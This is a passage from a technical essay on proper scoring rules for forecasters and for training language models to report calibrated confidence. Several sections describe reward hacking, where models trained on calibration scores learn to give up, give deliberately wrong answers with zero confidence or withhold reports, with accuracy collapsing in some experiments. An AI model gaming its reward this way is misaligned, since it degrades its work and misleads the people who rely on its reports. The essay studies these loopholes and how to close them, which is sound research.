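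0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 · (2/52) · r²,

which is lowest at r ≈ 0.74. Someone who believes 10% does best by reporting 74%.

More generally, suppose a strictly proper score has weight a if the outcome is yes and weight b if it is no. The best report is then pa/(pa + (1 − p)b), which equals p only if a = b or p is 0 or 1. If a two-year question has a 1% chance of ending with a yes on its first day and otherwise ends with a no, the best report for that day is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, apparently because their calculation uses 1 in place of 0.01.)

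The remedy is to give each day the same weight whether or not the question closes early. Metaculus does this by scoring the days between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as 0 and keeping them in the average. According to its FAQ, each day then works like a separate question with a fixed weight. These daily questions all have the same outcome, but the theorem doesn't require their outcomes to be independent.

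GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023, still describes an average over the days a forecast was active, with no correction for early closing. Good Judgment Inc, the company behind the site, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and that its in-house platform for professional forecasters used a proper rule.

### Leaving out the hard questions

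Many sites let people choose which questions to answer. Suppose a forecaster faces one question with a true probability of 0.9 and another with a true probability of 0.5. Truthful reports have expected squared errors of 0.09 and 0.25, for an average of 0.17. If she skips the second question, her average falls to 0.09. Her remaining report is still truthful, but she appears more accurate than an equally skilled forecaster who answered both.

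Sempere and Lawsen turn this into a general rule. A forecaster whose average squared error is q(1 − q), with q below one half, should skip every question whose true probability lies between q and 1 − q, even if she knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.09, she should answer only questions below 10% or above 90%. Any report between 30% and 70% is certain to worsen her average, because its squared error is above 0.3² = 0.09 whatever happens. A report of 40%, for example, has an error of at least 0.16.

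Letting forecasters choose their questions removes information but doesn't lead them to report falsely. A filter that depends on the reports can remove information and also lead to false reports. Suppose a program treats every report below 0.5 as an abstention and leaves it out of the average. The forecaster has already reported 0.9 on the easy question, and her other question has a true probability of 0.6. If she reports 0.6, her expected average is (0.09 + 0.24)/2 = 0.165. If she reports 0.49, the program drops the question and her expected average is 0.09.

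The program can remove this temptation by counting each dropped report as an error of 0.25, the squared error of a 50% report. A truthful report of 0.6 then has an expected error of 0.24, slightly better than being dropped. A forecaster who believes 0.4 also gains nothing by inflating her report, since her expected error would be 0.25 if she reported 0.5 and larger if she reported more.

GJ Open shows each forecaster's average Brier score over the questions they answered, so people can improve their average by choosing easy questions. The site forbids withdrawing a forecast, so they can't drop a question once a bad score looks likely. Ranking people who answered different questions also requires adjusting for difficulty. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) describes a way to make the ranking fairer by subtracting the mean score on each question and dividing by the standard deviation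 of the scores on it. Using the adjusted score as a reward would break the condition of fixed weights, because the spread of scores on a question usually depends on the outcome.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses a simpler adjustment for language models. It draws 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and compares each pair of models only on questions that both answered. If developers optimised a model for the difference in scores, it could improve its result by skipping questions on which it was likely to do worse than the other model.

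### Sums and the reward for taking part

When scores are summed instead of averaged, a forecaster answers a question if she expects a better score on it than she would get for skipping it, even if answering would lower her average.

If that comparison is too generous, people gain by answering everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a 2021 dispute over the rule Metaculus then used to award points. Everyone agreed the rule was proper, but the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected that it rewarded participation too much. On some questions, forecasters gained points even if they were as wrong as possible, so someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions could outscore someone who researched one question for an hour.

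Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied that the site benefits from more forecasts and that accurate ones still earned many more points. He also argued that the best strategy for people who answer every question without research is to copy the crowd forecast, which leaves it unchanged. Sempere and Lawsen were less comfortable with copying. One of them, a top-50 forecaster on the site, estimated that someone who always entered the crowd's median could reach the top 100 within a few months. They also said that copying makes the crowd forecast respond more slowly to news, because people who copy on many questions tend not to update.

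The theorem compares different reports on a given question. It doesn't cover the choice between answering and skipping, so it can't settle this dispute. A fixed bonus for every answer makes participation more attractive without changing the best report. Whether to offer one depends on what the organiser wants. A tournament organiser who posts as BenRoesch wrote that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem for his tournaments than the selection of questions.

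In late 2023, Metaculus replaced the points with two scores. The Baseline score compares a report with 50% on a yes-or-no question, and the Peer score compares it with other forecasters' reports. Both are based on the log score. A leaderboard that sums Baseline scores still rewards answering many questions. If the crowd forecasts 95% and such events happen 95% of the time, copying the crowd earns an average of about 71 points per question, compared with 100 for being certain of the right outcome. Careless answers are riskier than under the old points, because a Baseline score can fall to −897.

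Scoring forecasters against each other doesn't always stop them from gaining by copying. Suppose two forecasters report 20% and 60%, and a third reports their mean, 40%. If the event doesn't happen, her squared error is 0.16 and theirs average 0.20. If it does happen, hers is 0.36 and theirs average 0.40. Either way, she beats their average by 0.04, the variance of their two reports, without knowing anything about the question.

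GJ Open avoids this by subtracting the median of the crowd's scores instead of the mean. On a yes-or-no question with an odd number of forecasters, the median score belongs to the median report, so copying that report gains nothing. The Peer score uses a mean, and Metaculus acknowledges that its crowd forecast has a positive Peer score. To discourage copying, the site hides the crowd forecast at the beginning of many tournament questions.

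### A fixed set and a score for skipped questions

Sempere and Lawsen propose requiring an answer to every question. Alternatively, the site can enter the crowd's median for anyone who hasn't answered and average over all the questions. Suppose the crowd reports 0.7 on the coin flip in the earlier example, which has an expected squared error of 0.29. The forecaster's average is (0.09 + 0.29)/2 = 0.19 if she skips the coin flip and 0.17 if she answers it truthfully, so she now gets a better score by answering. This method rewards a forecaster for being more accurate than the crowd, even on a hard question.

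Summing scores relative to the same crowd forecast, with 0 for skipped questions, creates the same incentives. The two methods differ only by a constant factor and by the crowd's average score, which a single forecaster barely affects. An older Metaculus tournament rule applied this principle by scoring the days before a person's first forecast as 0, as if that person had entered the median. GJ Open contests and Metaculus tournaments now sum relative scores, with 0 for skipped questions. However, Metaculus prizes are not linear in that sum, because they are proportional to its square.

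Averaging relative scores over only the answered questions would bring back the selection problem. If the crowd gives 5% to something a forecaster knows is impossible, correcting it to 0% improves on the crowd's squared error by only 0.0025. A forecaster whose average improvement is larger than that would lower their average by submitting the correction, but would slightly raise their total if the scores were summed.

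Metaculus ran into a further problem when it designed a leaderboard for people who prefer to concentrate on fewer questions. It recounts that when it ranked people by average Peer score, those at the top had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, the winners had answered barely more than 30. It then gave anyone with fewer than 40 questions enough imaginary ones, each with a score of 0, to reach 40.

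Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* describes the current version, which divides the sum of a person's Peer scores by their total coverage. Coverage is the share of a question's lifetime during which the person had a forecast standing, added up over questions, and a total below 30 counts as 30. A person with 20 fully covered questions and an average score of +20 therefore gets 400/30 = 13.3. Another fully covered question that scores +5 raises this to 13.5, because the divisor stays at 30. For a person with 40 such questions, it lowers the result from 20 to 19.6. The leaderboard thus works like a sum below 30 and like an average above it, so forecasters above 30 still have a reason to skip questions on which they expect to score below their own average.

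The task is easier for a training program, which can present every question and assign a score to missing or unreadable reports. But if the reward is −(r − y)² and a missing report earns 0, the model maximizes its expected reward by withholding a readable report whenever it is uncertain. A default of −0.25 removes this incentive, because a truthful report has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is never below −0.25. The two rewards are equal at p = 0.5, so a slightly lower default is needed to make reporting the better choice there too.

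### Averages that reward study weakly

An average that keeps reports truthful can still give people little reason to acquire the knowledge that good reports require, and it rewards some kinds of knowledge more than others. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. Reporting these base rates gives an average squared error of 0.149. Predicting all the rare events perfectly lowers it to 0.125, while reducing the error on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 lowers it to about 0.10. The designer could give the rare-event questions more weight without changing the best report on any question.

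Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, ask which proper scoring rules give the strongest incentive for effort when scores must stay within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. Their question came from peer grading, in which students review each other's homework. Teachers need to reward careful reviews but can't award more than full marks.

An exam has 20 true-or-false questions. A student who hasn't studied thinks each answer is equally likely to be true or false. Studying reveals each answer with probability 0.05, independently of the others. A report of 50% earns half a point, and any other report earns 1 point if it is on the correct side of 50% and nothing otherwise. A truthful student who believes an answer is true with probability p therefore expects to earn the larger of p and 1 − p. The graph of this expected score against p is a V with its lowest point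 at one half, and the paper calls such rules V-shaped. Like a single threshold bet, they are proper but not strictly proper.

Studying raises the student's expected average from 0.5 to 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, a gain of only 0.025. With the score 1 − (r − y)², based on the Brier score, the gain is even smaller, at 0.0125, because a report of 50% already earns 0.75.

Suppose the student reports on all 20 questions but the teacher scores only the answer the student is surest of, the one with the report furthest from 50%. The chance of learning at least one answer by studying is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Studying therefore raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82. This gain of about 0.32 is nearly 13 times the gain under the average. Li and colleagues show that the advantage grows in proportion to the number of questions. If each of n answers becomes known with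 probability 1/n, the gain under the average is 1/(2n), while the gain from scoring the surest question stays above 0.31.

This rule, called *max-over-separate*, breaks a condition of the theorem because the reports determine which question counts, but it is truthful for a different reason. The teacher scores a truthful student on the question with the highest expected score. Misreporting may change which question the teacher scores. But on any question, a false report can't earn more on average than a truthful one, and a truthful report can't earn more on average than it would on the question a truthful student is scored on. As Li and colleagues point out, the teacher could equally let the student choose the question after studying, since the student would pick the same one.

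The rule gives only a weak incentive to report truthfully. If a student is 90% sure of one answer and 60% sure of another, she can report 80% on the second without changing her score, because the rule still scores her on the first. A designer who wants calibrated confidence on every question can't rely on max-over-separate alone. Mixing in a strictly proper average solves this, since truthful reports maximise both parts. With 90% of the weight on the surest question and 10% on the Brier-based average, studying still gains about 0.29 in the exam example.

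### Why scoring the surest question is noisier

Averaging scores over many questions reduces the effect of luck. Suppose a student is 80% sure of each of 20 answers, and the outcomes are independent. Her expected V-shaped score is 0.8 whether only one question counts or all 20 are averaged. If only one counts, she gets 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.40. Averaging all 20 reduces the standard deviation to 0.09. Under the one-question rule, a student who knows one answer for certain also gets the same score, 1, as a student who knows all of them.

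A teacher can compromise by dividing the exam into groups, scoring the surest question in each and averaging over the groups. In the example where studying reveals each answer with probability 0.05, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Gain from studying | Standard deviation of the score after studying |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 20 questions | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Surest question in each of four groups, averaged | 0.113 | 0.105 |
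| Surest of all 20 questions | 0.321 | 0.240 |

The noise rises almost in proportion to the gain, so the ratio of gain to noise improves only from about 1.0 to 1.3. The larger gain is still valuable in itself to a teacher who can't exceed full marks. In model training, the ratio matters more, because the designer can often multiply a reward by ten without changing the best report.

Li and colleagues also assume that the student studies either everything or nothing. If the student can study one question at a time, knowing one answer guarantees full marks under max-over-separate, so the student has no reason to learn a second. Li and colleagues describe a follow-up that covers separate efforts on separate tasks and requires several correct predictions instead of one.

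### Scoring written reviews with a language model

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, apply these rules to written peer reviews. For each homework problem, ChatGPT summarises the instructor's reviews of several submissions into a list of points, such as a particular mistake in a proof. It then records whether each review, by the instructor or a student, agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't address it. The instructor's reviews provide the correct answers and show how often each point applies. Wu and Hartline assume that students either know whether a point applies or know only how often it does, so leaving a point out counts as "I don't know".

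The V-shaped rule adapts to the frequencies by giving the highest scores to correct claims that are surprising. If a mistake appears in 10% of submissions, a rule that gives 0.5 for "I don't know" can give 1 for correctly spotting the mistake and about 0.56 for correctly saying it is absent. A student therefore gains little by confirming what is almost always true. The list of points comes from the instructor's reviews, so students can't add easy claims, as they could if the program scored every claim in a text.

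Wu and Hartline compared averaging, max-over-separate and combinations of the two on reviews from real courses. Scores based on the written reviews matched the instructor's ranking of the reviews more closely than scores based on the students' numerical grades did. They also agreed better with students' overall course grades than the instructor's own review scores did. Truthfulness is guaranteed only if ChatGPT reads the reviews correctly, because a student who expects it to misread a statement may do better by writing something else. Wu and Hartline suggest that such scores could help train language models, but they did not test this.

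## Scoring the answer and the confidence together

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change whether it rains, a language model that states its confidence in its own answer can change p, the probability that the answer is correct, by choosing a different answer. A proper score guarantees that reporting p truthfully gives the best expected score for any given p. The designer also has to check which p gives the highest expected score when the model reports truthfully.

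### Why a calibration score alone rewards giving up

If the reward is the Brier score alone, −(r − y)², a truthful report earns −p(1 − p) on average. That is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and 0, the highest possible reward, for an answer that is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Since a model can rarely produce an answer that is certain to be right, the reliable way to earn 0 is to write nonsense and report 0%. The log score has the same flaw: a truthful report of 60% earns −0.67 on average, while a report of 0% on an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0.

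Damani and colleagues further trained their correctness-trained HotpotQA model with the Brier score as the only reward for content. Its accuracy fell from 63% to zero. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its squared error and calibration error were both 0, so its results looked perfect on those two measures alone. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each score alone on four datasets, and accuracy did not exceed 0.03% on any group of questions.

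Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. The model learns to answer wrongly or give up because a wrong answer with low confidence earns a higher reward than an honest attempt. This can happen on every question, as here, or only on the difficult ones.

### Adding a reward for correctness

Damani and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score. The reward is y − (r − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and r is the reported confidence. This equals the average of the rescaled bets over all thresholds. If an answer has probability p of being right, a truthful report now earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which rises with p. If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, it earns 0.36 on average, while an alternative with a 30% chance earns 0.09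 and nonsense earns 0.

Their theorem shows that, for any answer, reporting the probability that the answer is right maximizes the expected reward. It also shows that, among answers with truthful reports, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

The second property depends on the balance between the two terms. If the designer multiplies the squared error by a weight k, a truthful report earns

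p − kp(1 − p).

For k = 2, an honest attempt scores p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p, the chance of success, is below one half. A model with a 40% chance of success scores −0.08 on average for an honest attempt and 0 for giving up. For any k above 1, giving up has the higher average score whenever p is below 1 − 1/k.

The table shows the average reward for a truthful report when a correct answer earns one extra point:

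| True probability p | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (giving up) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | −0.080 | −0.225 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | −0.125 | −0.312 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | −0.193 |
| 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.720 | 0.575 |

A model could also make a partial effort. Tan and colleagues point out that it can lower its chance of success to any level by mixing nonsense into its honest attempts. But this never earns the most, because the expected reward for truthful reports is a convex function of p, as Savage's theorem requires, and a convex function is highest at one end of any interval. The best strategy on each question is therefore either to try as hard as possible or to give up completely.

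### Why the correctness bonus can't rescue the log score

Write f(r) for the reward when the answer is right and g(r) for the reward when it is wrong. A truthful report earns p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p) on average. Now suppose the model finds a slightly better answer, so that p rises a little and the report rises with it. The change in the report has almost no effect on the expected reward, because the report was already at its best value. What matters is that the model now receives f slightly more often and g slightly less often. The slope of the expected reward is therefore

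f(p) − g(p).

Better answers earn more reward as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one with the same stated confidence. Under a proper score, the reward for a right answer never falls as confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer never increases, so the designer only has to compare the two near zero confidence. With the Brier score weighted by k, a right answer with confidence 0 earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the condition holds if k is at most 1. With the log score, the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches 0, and no finite bonus can make up for that.

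Damani and colleagues prove the general version. If the reward is a bonus λ for correctness minus a proper penalty S, giving the most accurate answer earns the most exactly when S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) never exceeds λ. The last line of their printed proof omits λ, apparently by mistake. A large enough bonus satisfies this condition for any bounded penalty. For the log score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is large enough. With the log score and a bonus of one point, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns more whenever p is below about 0.65.

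Some unbounded scores are safe, however. The Brier-log hybrid, which comes from averaging the original quiz payoffs, has an unlimited penalty for confident mistakes, but a right answer still scores −ln(1 − r) more than a wrong one at the same confidence r. The log score can make wrong answers attractive because its penalty for being right with low confidence is unlimited, not because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

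Damani and colleagues built a guessing game to test whether a model would learn to use this loophole in training. Each round had five options with hidden probabilities. The model was given up to five past draws and had to predict the next one. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was very unsure. After training on 10,000 examples with RLCR, the model was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. The model trained with the log version answered −1 in nearly every round and never predicted correctly.

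On HotpotQA, where the prompt did not mention the option of giving up, the log version did not collapse. It reached an accuracy of 59.5% and a calibration error of 0.07, slightly worse than RLCR's 62.1% and 0.03. Training can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so a model that rarely gives up at the start of training may not learn to exploit the loophole.

### Accuracy and calibration under RLCR

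For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and, separately, on 15,000 problems with numerical answers from the mathematics dataset Big-Math. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and its confidence. For comparison, they trained a second seven-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether answers from the model trained for correctness were right.

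| Training data | Method | Accuracy, same field | Calibration error, same field | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness, then classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | **0.03** | 56.2% | **0.21** |
| Big-Math | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
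| Big-Math | Correctness, then classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Big-Math | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | **0.25** |

(The classifier rows use cross-entropy training. A version trained on squared error did better on the other datasets after mathematics training, with a calibration error of 0.27.)

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point within the training field, and it matched or beat the classifier on calibration without needing a second large model. Its results were weaker outside the training field. After training on mathematics, the squared error of its confidence reports on other subjects was 0.28, while a model that reports 50% for every answer would have scored 0.25. After training on HotpotQA, the error was 0.21, so those reports carried useful information.

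A model can also look well calibrated on average if the difficulty of the questions happens to match its usual confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, all the methods were right about 90% of the time. The correctness-trained model looked well calibrated there because it always reports confidence between 85% and 100%.

The reward improved calibration more than the request to think about uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the uncertainty analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 to 113 tokens. Adding the analysis to the correctness-trained model lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward also helped some base models more than others. It reduced the calibration error of OLMo-2-7B from 0.38 to 0.09, but that of Qwen3-8B only from 0.36 to 0.23.

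One variant shows how accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to the reward. Before the mathematics training, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This improved calibration, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. An instruction in the prompt not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

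*RL-ARC* repeated the comparison on mathematics and found larger losses of accuracy. RLCR scored 54.8% against 56.9% for correctness rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, and 66.0% against 66.6% on Qwen3-8B. On an 8B Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, it scored 52.1% against 59.5%. The theorem compares expected rewards for a given set of possible answers, so it doesn't guarantee that a model learns to solve problems equally quickly under both rewards.

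### Which rewards protect accuracy

RLCR pays the same bonus for every correct answer. Tan and colleagues let f and g be any two smooth functions of confidence and ask when a reward encourages both accuracy and truthful reports. They set three conditions:

- *Interpretability*: the reward for a right answer rises with confidence, and the reward for a wrong one falls.
- *Proper scoring*: the truthful report has the highest expected reward.
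- *Best effort*: the expected reward for a truthful report rises with the probability of being right.

They call a reward that meets all three conditions *non-hackable*. In the weak version, the rewards may also stay level or tie. The first condition follows from the second, so only the second and third need checking.

Their main equivalence is that a reward is weakly non-hackable if and only if it is a weighted average of the quiz's answer-or-abstain threshold bets, with no negative weights, plus an offset. The offset is one fixed amount for right answers and one for wrong answers, and the amount for right answers must be at least as large.

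A model that gives up and reports 0% confidence declines every bet and gets 0 from each. In any bet it accepts, a right answer earns more than a wrong one, so deliberately giving a worse answer can't raise its score unless the offset is larger for wrong answers.

The table uses the earlier scale, where a standard bet at threshold t gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. The last column shows the difference between the two fixed amounts.

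| Reward | Weight on the bet at threshold t | Offset in favour of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 1 |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| RLCR (k = 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1/(1 − t) | 0 |
| Correctness plus log score | 1/(t(1 − t)) | minus infinity |

RLCR is exactly at the limit, with no offset to spare. The log score weights thresholds near zero so heavily that a right answer would earn an infinite amount from those bets alone. To keep the reward finite, it in effect subtracts an infinite amount from every right answer.

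To get a model to abstain when it is unsure, Tan and colleagues suggest choosing a confidence q and subtracting f(q) from the reward for right answers and g(q) from the reward for wrong ones. They describe q as the confidence below which abstaining is better, but the actual threshold can be higher. With RLCR and q = 0.25, a truthful report earns (p − 0.25)² on average, which is lowest at p = 0.25. Giving up earns 0.0625, which beats an honest attempt at any p below 0.5. A simpler method is to keep RLCR unchanged and give a fixed reward of t² for saying "I don't know". An honest attempt earns p² on average, so abstaining is better exactly when p is below t.

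### Giving up on the hard questions

Tan and colleagues tested these incentives on Qwen2.5-3B. Their version of HotpotQA, HotpotQA-Modified, removes two source paragraphs at random from each question, which makes the question harder if the model needed them. They also used DeepMath-103K, the set of mathematics problems on which the hybrid had lost accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each level of difficulty. All the rewards in it include a correctness term, and the weights apply to the calibration term.

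| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 39.4 | 41.9 |
| Brier, weight 1 (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 38.0 | 39.8 |
| Brier, weight 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log score, weight 1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log score, weight 0.19 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 53.3 | 40.6 | 42.6 |
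| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 33.1 | 22.6 | 29.2 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling the Brier weight removed about a sixth of the correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the algebra, since giving up earns more only when p is below one half. The log score with weight 1, which raises that threshold to 0.65, removed more correct answers at every level of difficulty. By the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

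Selective giving up is easy to miss because overall accuracy can still rise during training if the model improves on easy questions while it gives up on hard ones. Calibration measures don't reveal the problem either, since a wrong answer reported with 0% confidence counts as a perfect forecast. A designer can detect it by comparing the model's accuracy at each level of difficulty with the accuracy of a model trained on correctness alone.

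Some results don't fit the threshold of one half. On the hard part of Big-Math, correctness training reached only 32.3% accuracy, yet training with the Brier score at weight 2 still reached 31.9%. On DeepMath, the same reward wiped out accuracy even on the easy part, where correctness training reached 53.1%. One possible explanation is that the model learned a single habit for each dataset. Attempts succeeded on most of the easier Big-Math questions (about 95% on the easy part and 75% on the medium part) but often failed on DeepMath. Tan and colleagues leave the question open.

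The theorems also assume that the model reports truthfully, but an overconfident model doesn't do this at the start of training. Suppose it reports 99% for every answer. An attempt then earns less on average than giving up if its chance of success is below about 50% under RLCR, or about 79% under the Brier-log hybrid. An attempt with a truthful report would beat giving up under both rewards, but the model may learn to give up before it learns to report truthfully. This might have contributed to the hybrid's loss of accuracy on DeepMath. It can't explain the loss on its own, because the same reward lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points on HotpotQA-Modified.

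### Limiting the log score

The log score with weight 0.19 preserved accuracy because Tan and colleagues also limited the reports. Their models chose a whole number from 0 to 100, which the program converted to a probability between about 0.5% and 99.5%. They set the weight to 1/ln 202 (about 0.19) so that a right answer with the lowest possible report, 1/202, scores 0. A wrong answer with that report scores about −0.001. A right answer therefore scores higher than a wrong one at every permitted report, which closes the loophole.

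The weight only has to shrink slowly as the limits on reported confidence widen. If the lowest allowed report were one in a million, a weight of about 0.07 would be small enough. Reducing the weight also doesn't make the calibration incentive negligible. When the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.9 instead lowers the average reward by 0.029 under this reward and by 0.040 under RLCR.

Clipping the reported confidence, for example by treating every report below 1% as 1%, would not prevent this loophole if the program scored only calibration. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with the lowest confidence, would still score higher than an honest attempt at a difficult question.

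### Rewards that tolerate overconfidence or underconfidence

Tan and colleagues used only non-hackable rewards to shift the weight from low thresholds to high ones. They define a reward as biased towards overconfidence if it always penalizes overstating p less than understating p by the same amount.

At the overconfident end of this spectrum, almost all the weight is on thresholds near 0, where a wrong answer carries almost no penalty, so the average approaches the plain correctness reward. RLCR is in the middle, and the Brier-log hybrid is at the other end.

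The rewards near the correctness end also give a weak incentive for calibration overall. Under the reward that Tan and colleagues call Overconfidence-1000, when the true probability is 0.7, overstating it by 0.2 lowers the average reward by 0.004 and understating it by 0.2 lowers it by 0.006. Under RLCR, either error lowers the average reward by 0.040. The overconfidence that remained after training with Overconfidence-1000 may therefore have come as much from the small size of both penalties as from the difference between them.

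### Scoring the confidence after the answer is fixed

The designer can also keep the calibration reward from acting on the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-8B-Instruct first answered TriviaQA questions. Training then treated each answer as part of the input and rewarded only the confidence that followed, a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward was a clipped log score with no correctness term. It would encourage giving up if it also acted on the answer, but once the answer is fixed, any strictly proper score favours the truthful report.

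Damani and colleagues tried a similar design on their correctness-trained model, applying a Brier-score reward only to the words of the uncertainty analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, whereas it had fallen to zero when the same reward acted on the whole response. The calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. The reported confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones in only 53% of pairs, compared with 69% for RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest that correctness training may make calibration harder to learn afterwards, or that learning correctness and calibration together helps with both.

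Holding the answer fixed removes the incentive to make it worse, but training the confidence can still affect later answers because the same parameters produce both.

Ma and colleagues train for both objectives in one run but give the confidence statement its own reward. This separation helps because their confidence reward is based on absolute distance. Adding −|r − y| to the correctness reward instead would lead a model with less than a 50% chance of success to report 0. It would then earn 0 whether its answer was right or wrong, so it would have no incentive to answer correctly. Separate rewards avoid this problem, but the absolute distance still encourages the model to exaggerate its confidence toward 0 or 1.

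Damani and colleagues also tested a reward that gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining, with no confidence report. Accuracy was 62.1%, but the calibration error was 0.31 when they later asked the model for its confidence. One might expect this, since the reward only trains the model to judge whether its chance of being right is above one half.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

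*RL-ARC* asks the model to report its confidence in its answer, a, and its confidence in the reasoning that led to it, s. The reward is the RLCR reward minus an extra penalty, which is a multiple of (a − s)² if the answer is right and a multiple of s² if it is wrong. The penalty is meant to make the model report high confidence in an answer only when its confidence in the reasoning is also high.

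This reward isn't proper. The program checks only the answer, so the model can choose s simply to reduce the penalty. If both penalties have the same weight λ, the best choice is s = pa, and the best confidence in the answer is then

a = p / (1 + λp(1 − p)).

The answer confidence that maximizes expected reward is below the true probability p whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 and p = 0.7, the model does best by reporting 0.58 for the answer and 0.40 for the reasoning. With λ = 0.1, it would report 0.69 for the answer, so a small weight λ distorts the report only slightly. The reward still encourages accuracy, because the highest expected reward, p²/(1 + λp(1 − p)), rises with p.

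In the experiments, the method improved on RLCR in both calibration and accuracy. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.18 on mathematics and 0.16 on other subjects, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 for RLCR. Its accuracy on mathematics was 56.5%, close to the 56.9% it reached with correctness rewards. The Llama model reached 56.7% accuracy, recovering more than half of what it had lost under RLCR.

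The formula lowers all the confidence reports, which may explain part of the better calibration, since models trained with RLCR are still overconfident on unfamiliar subjects. But it doesn't change the order of the reports, so it can't explain why Qwen3-8B ranked right answers above wrong ones in 83% of pairs on mathematics, compared with 76% under RLCR. Writing a separate judgement of the reasoning may help the model notice its mistakes.

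### Several answers in one response

Some questions, such as which illnesses fit a patient's symptoms, may need more than one answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* extends RLCR to responses with several different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. With three answers, each correct answer adds a full point, while each squared error has a weight of one third. Because that weight is below 1, giving a wrong answer with confidence 0 never earns more on average than making an honest attempt and reporting confidence truthfully.

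The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset of medical diagnoses, and compared it with a single-answer RLCR model sampled three times per case. Its sets of three answers contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for the single-answer model, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But the first diagnosis on its list was right in only 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The reward counts correct diagnoses wherever they appear in the list, so it gives the model no incentive to put the most likely one first.

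## Several confidence reports in one response

A long answer usually mixes statements the model is confident about with others it isn't. A single confidence report for the whole text doesn't show readers which sentences to check, so several methods train models to attach a report to each sentence, claim or step. The designer can score each report against its own statement and average the scores, but this requires checking every statement. Merging the reports into one number and scoring that number against the final answer requires less checking, but does little to constrain the individual reports.

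### Merging the reports on the steps of a solution

Wu and colleagues merged the confidence reports when they extended their mathematics training to individual steps. Their model reasons in private, then writes a solution in steps, each with a confidence and a short explanation of any doubt. Because later steps depend on earlier ones, the researchers propose highlighting doubtful steps instead of deleting them. The training data contain only the correct final answers, so the program merges the step confidences into one number m and scores it against the final answer with the same averaged reward as before, now 2my − m².

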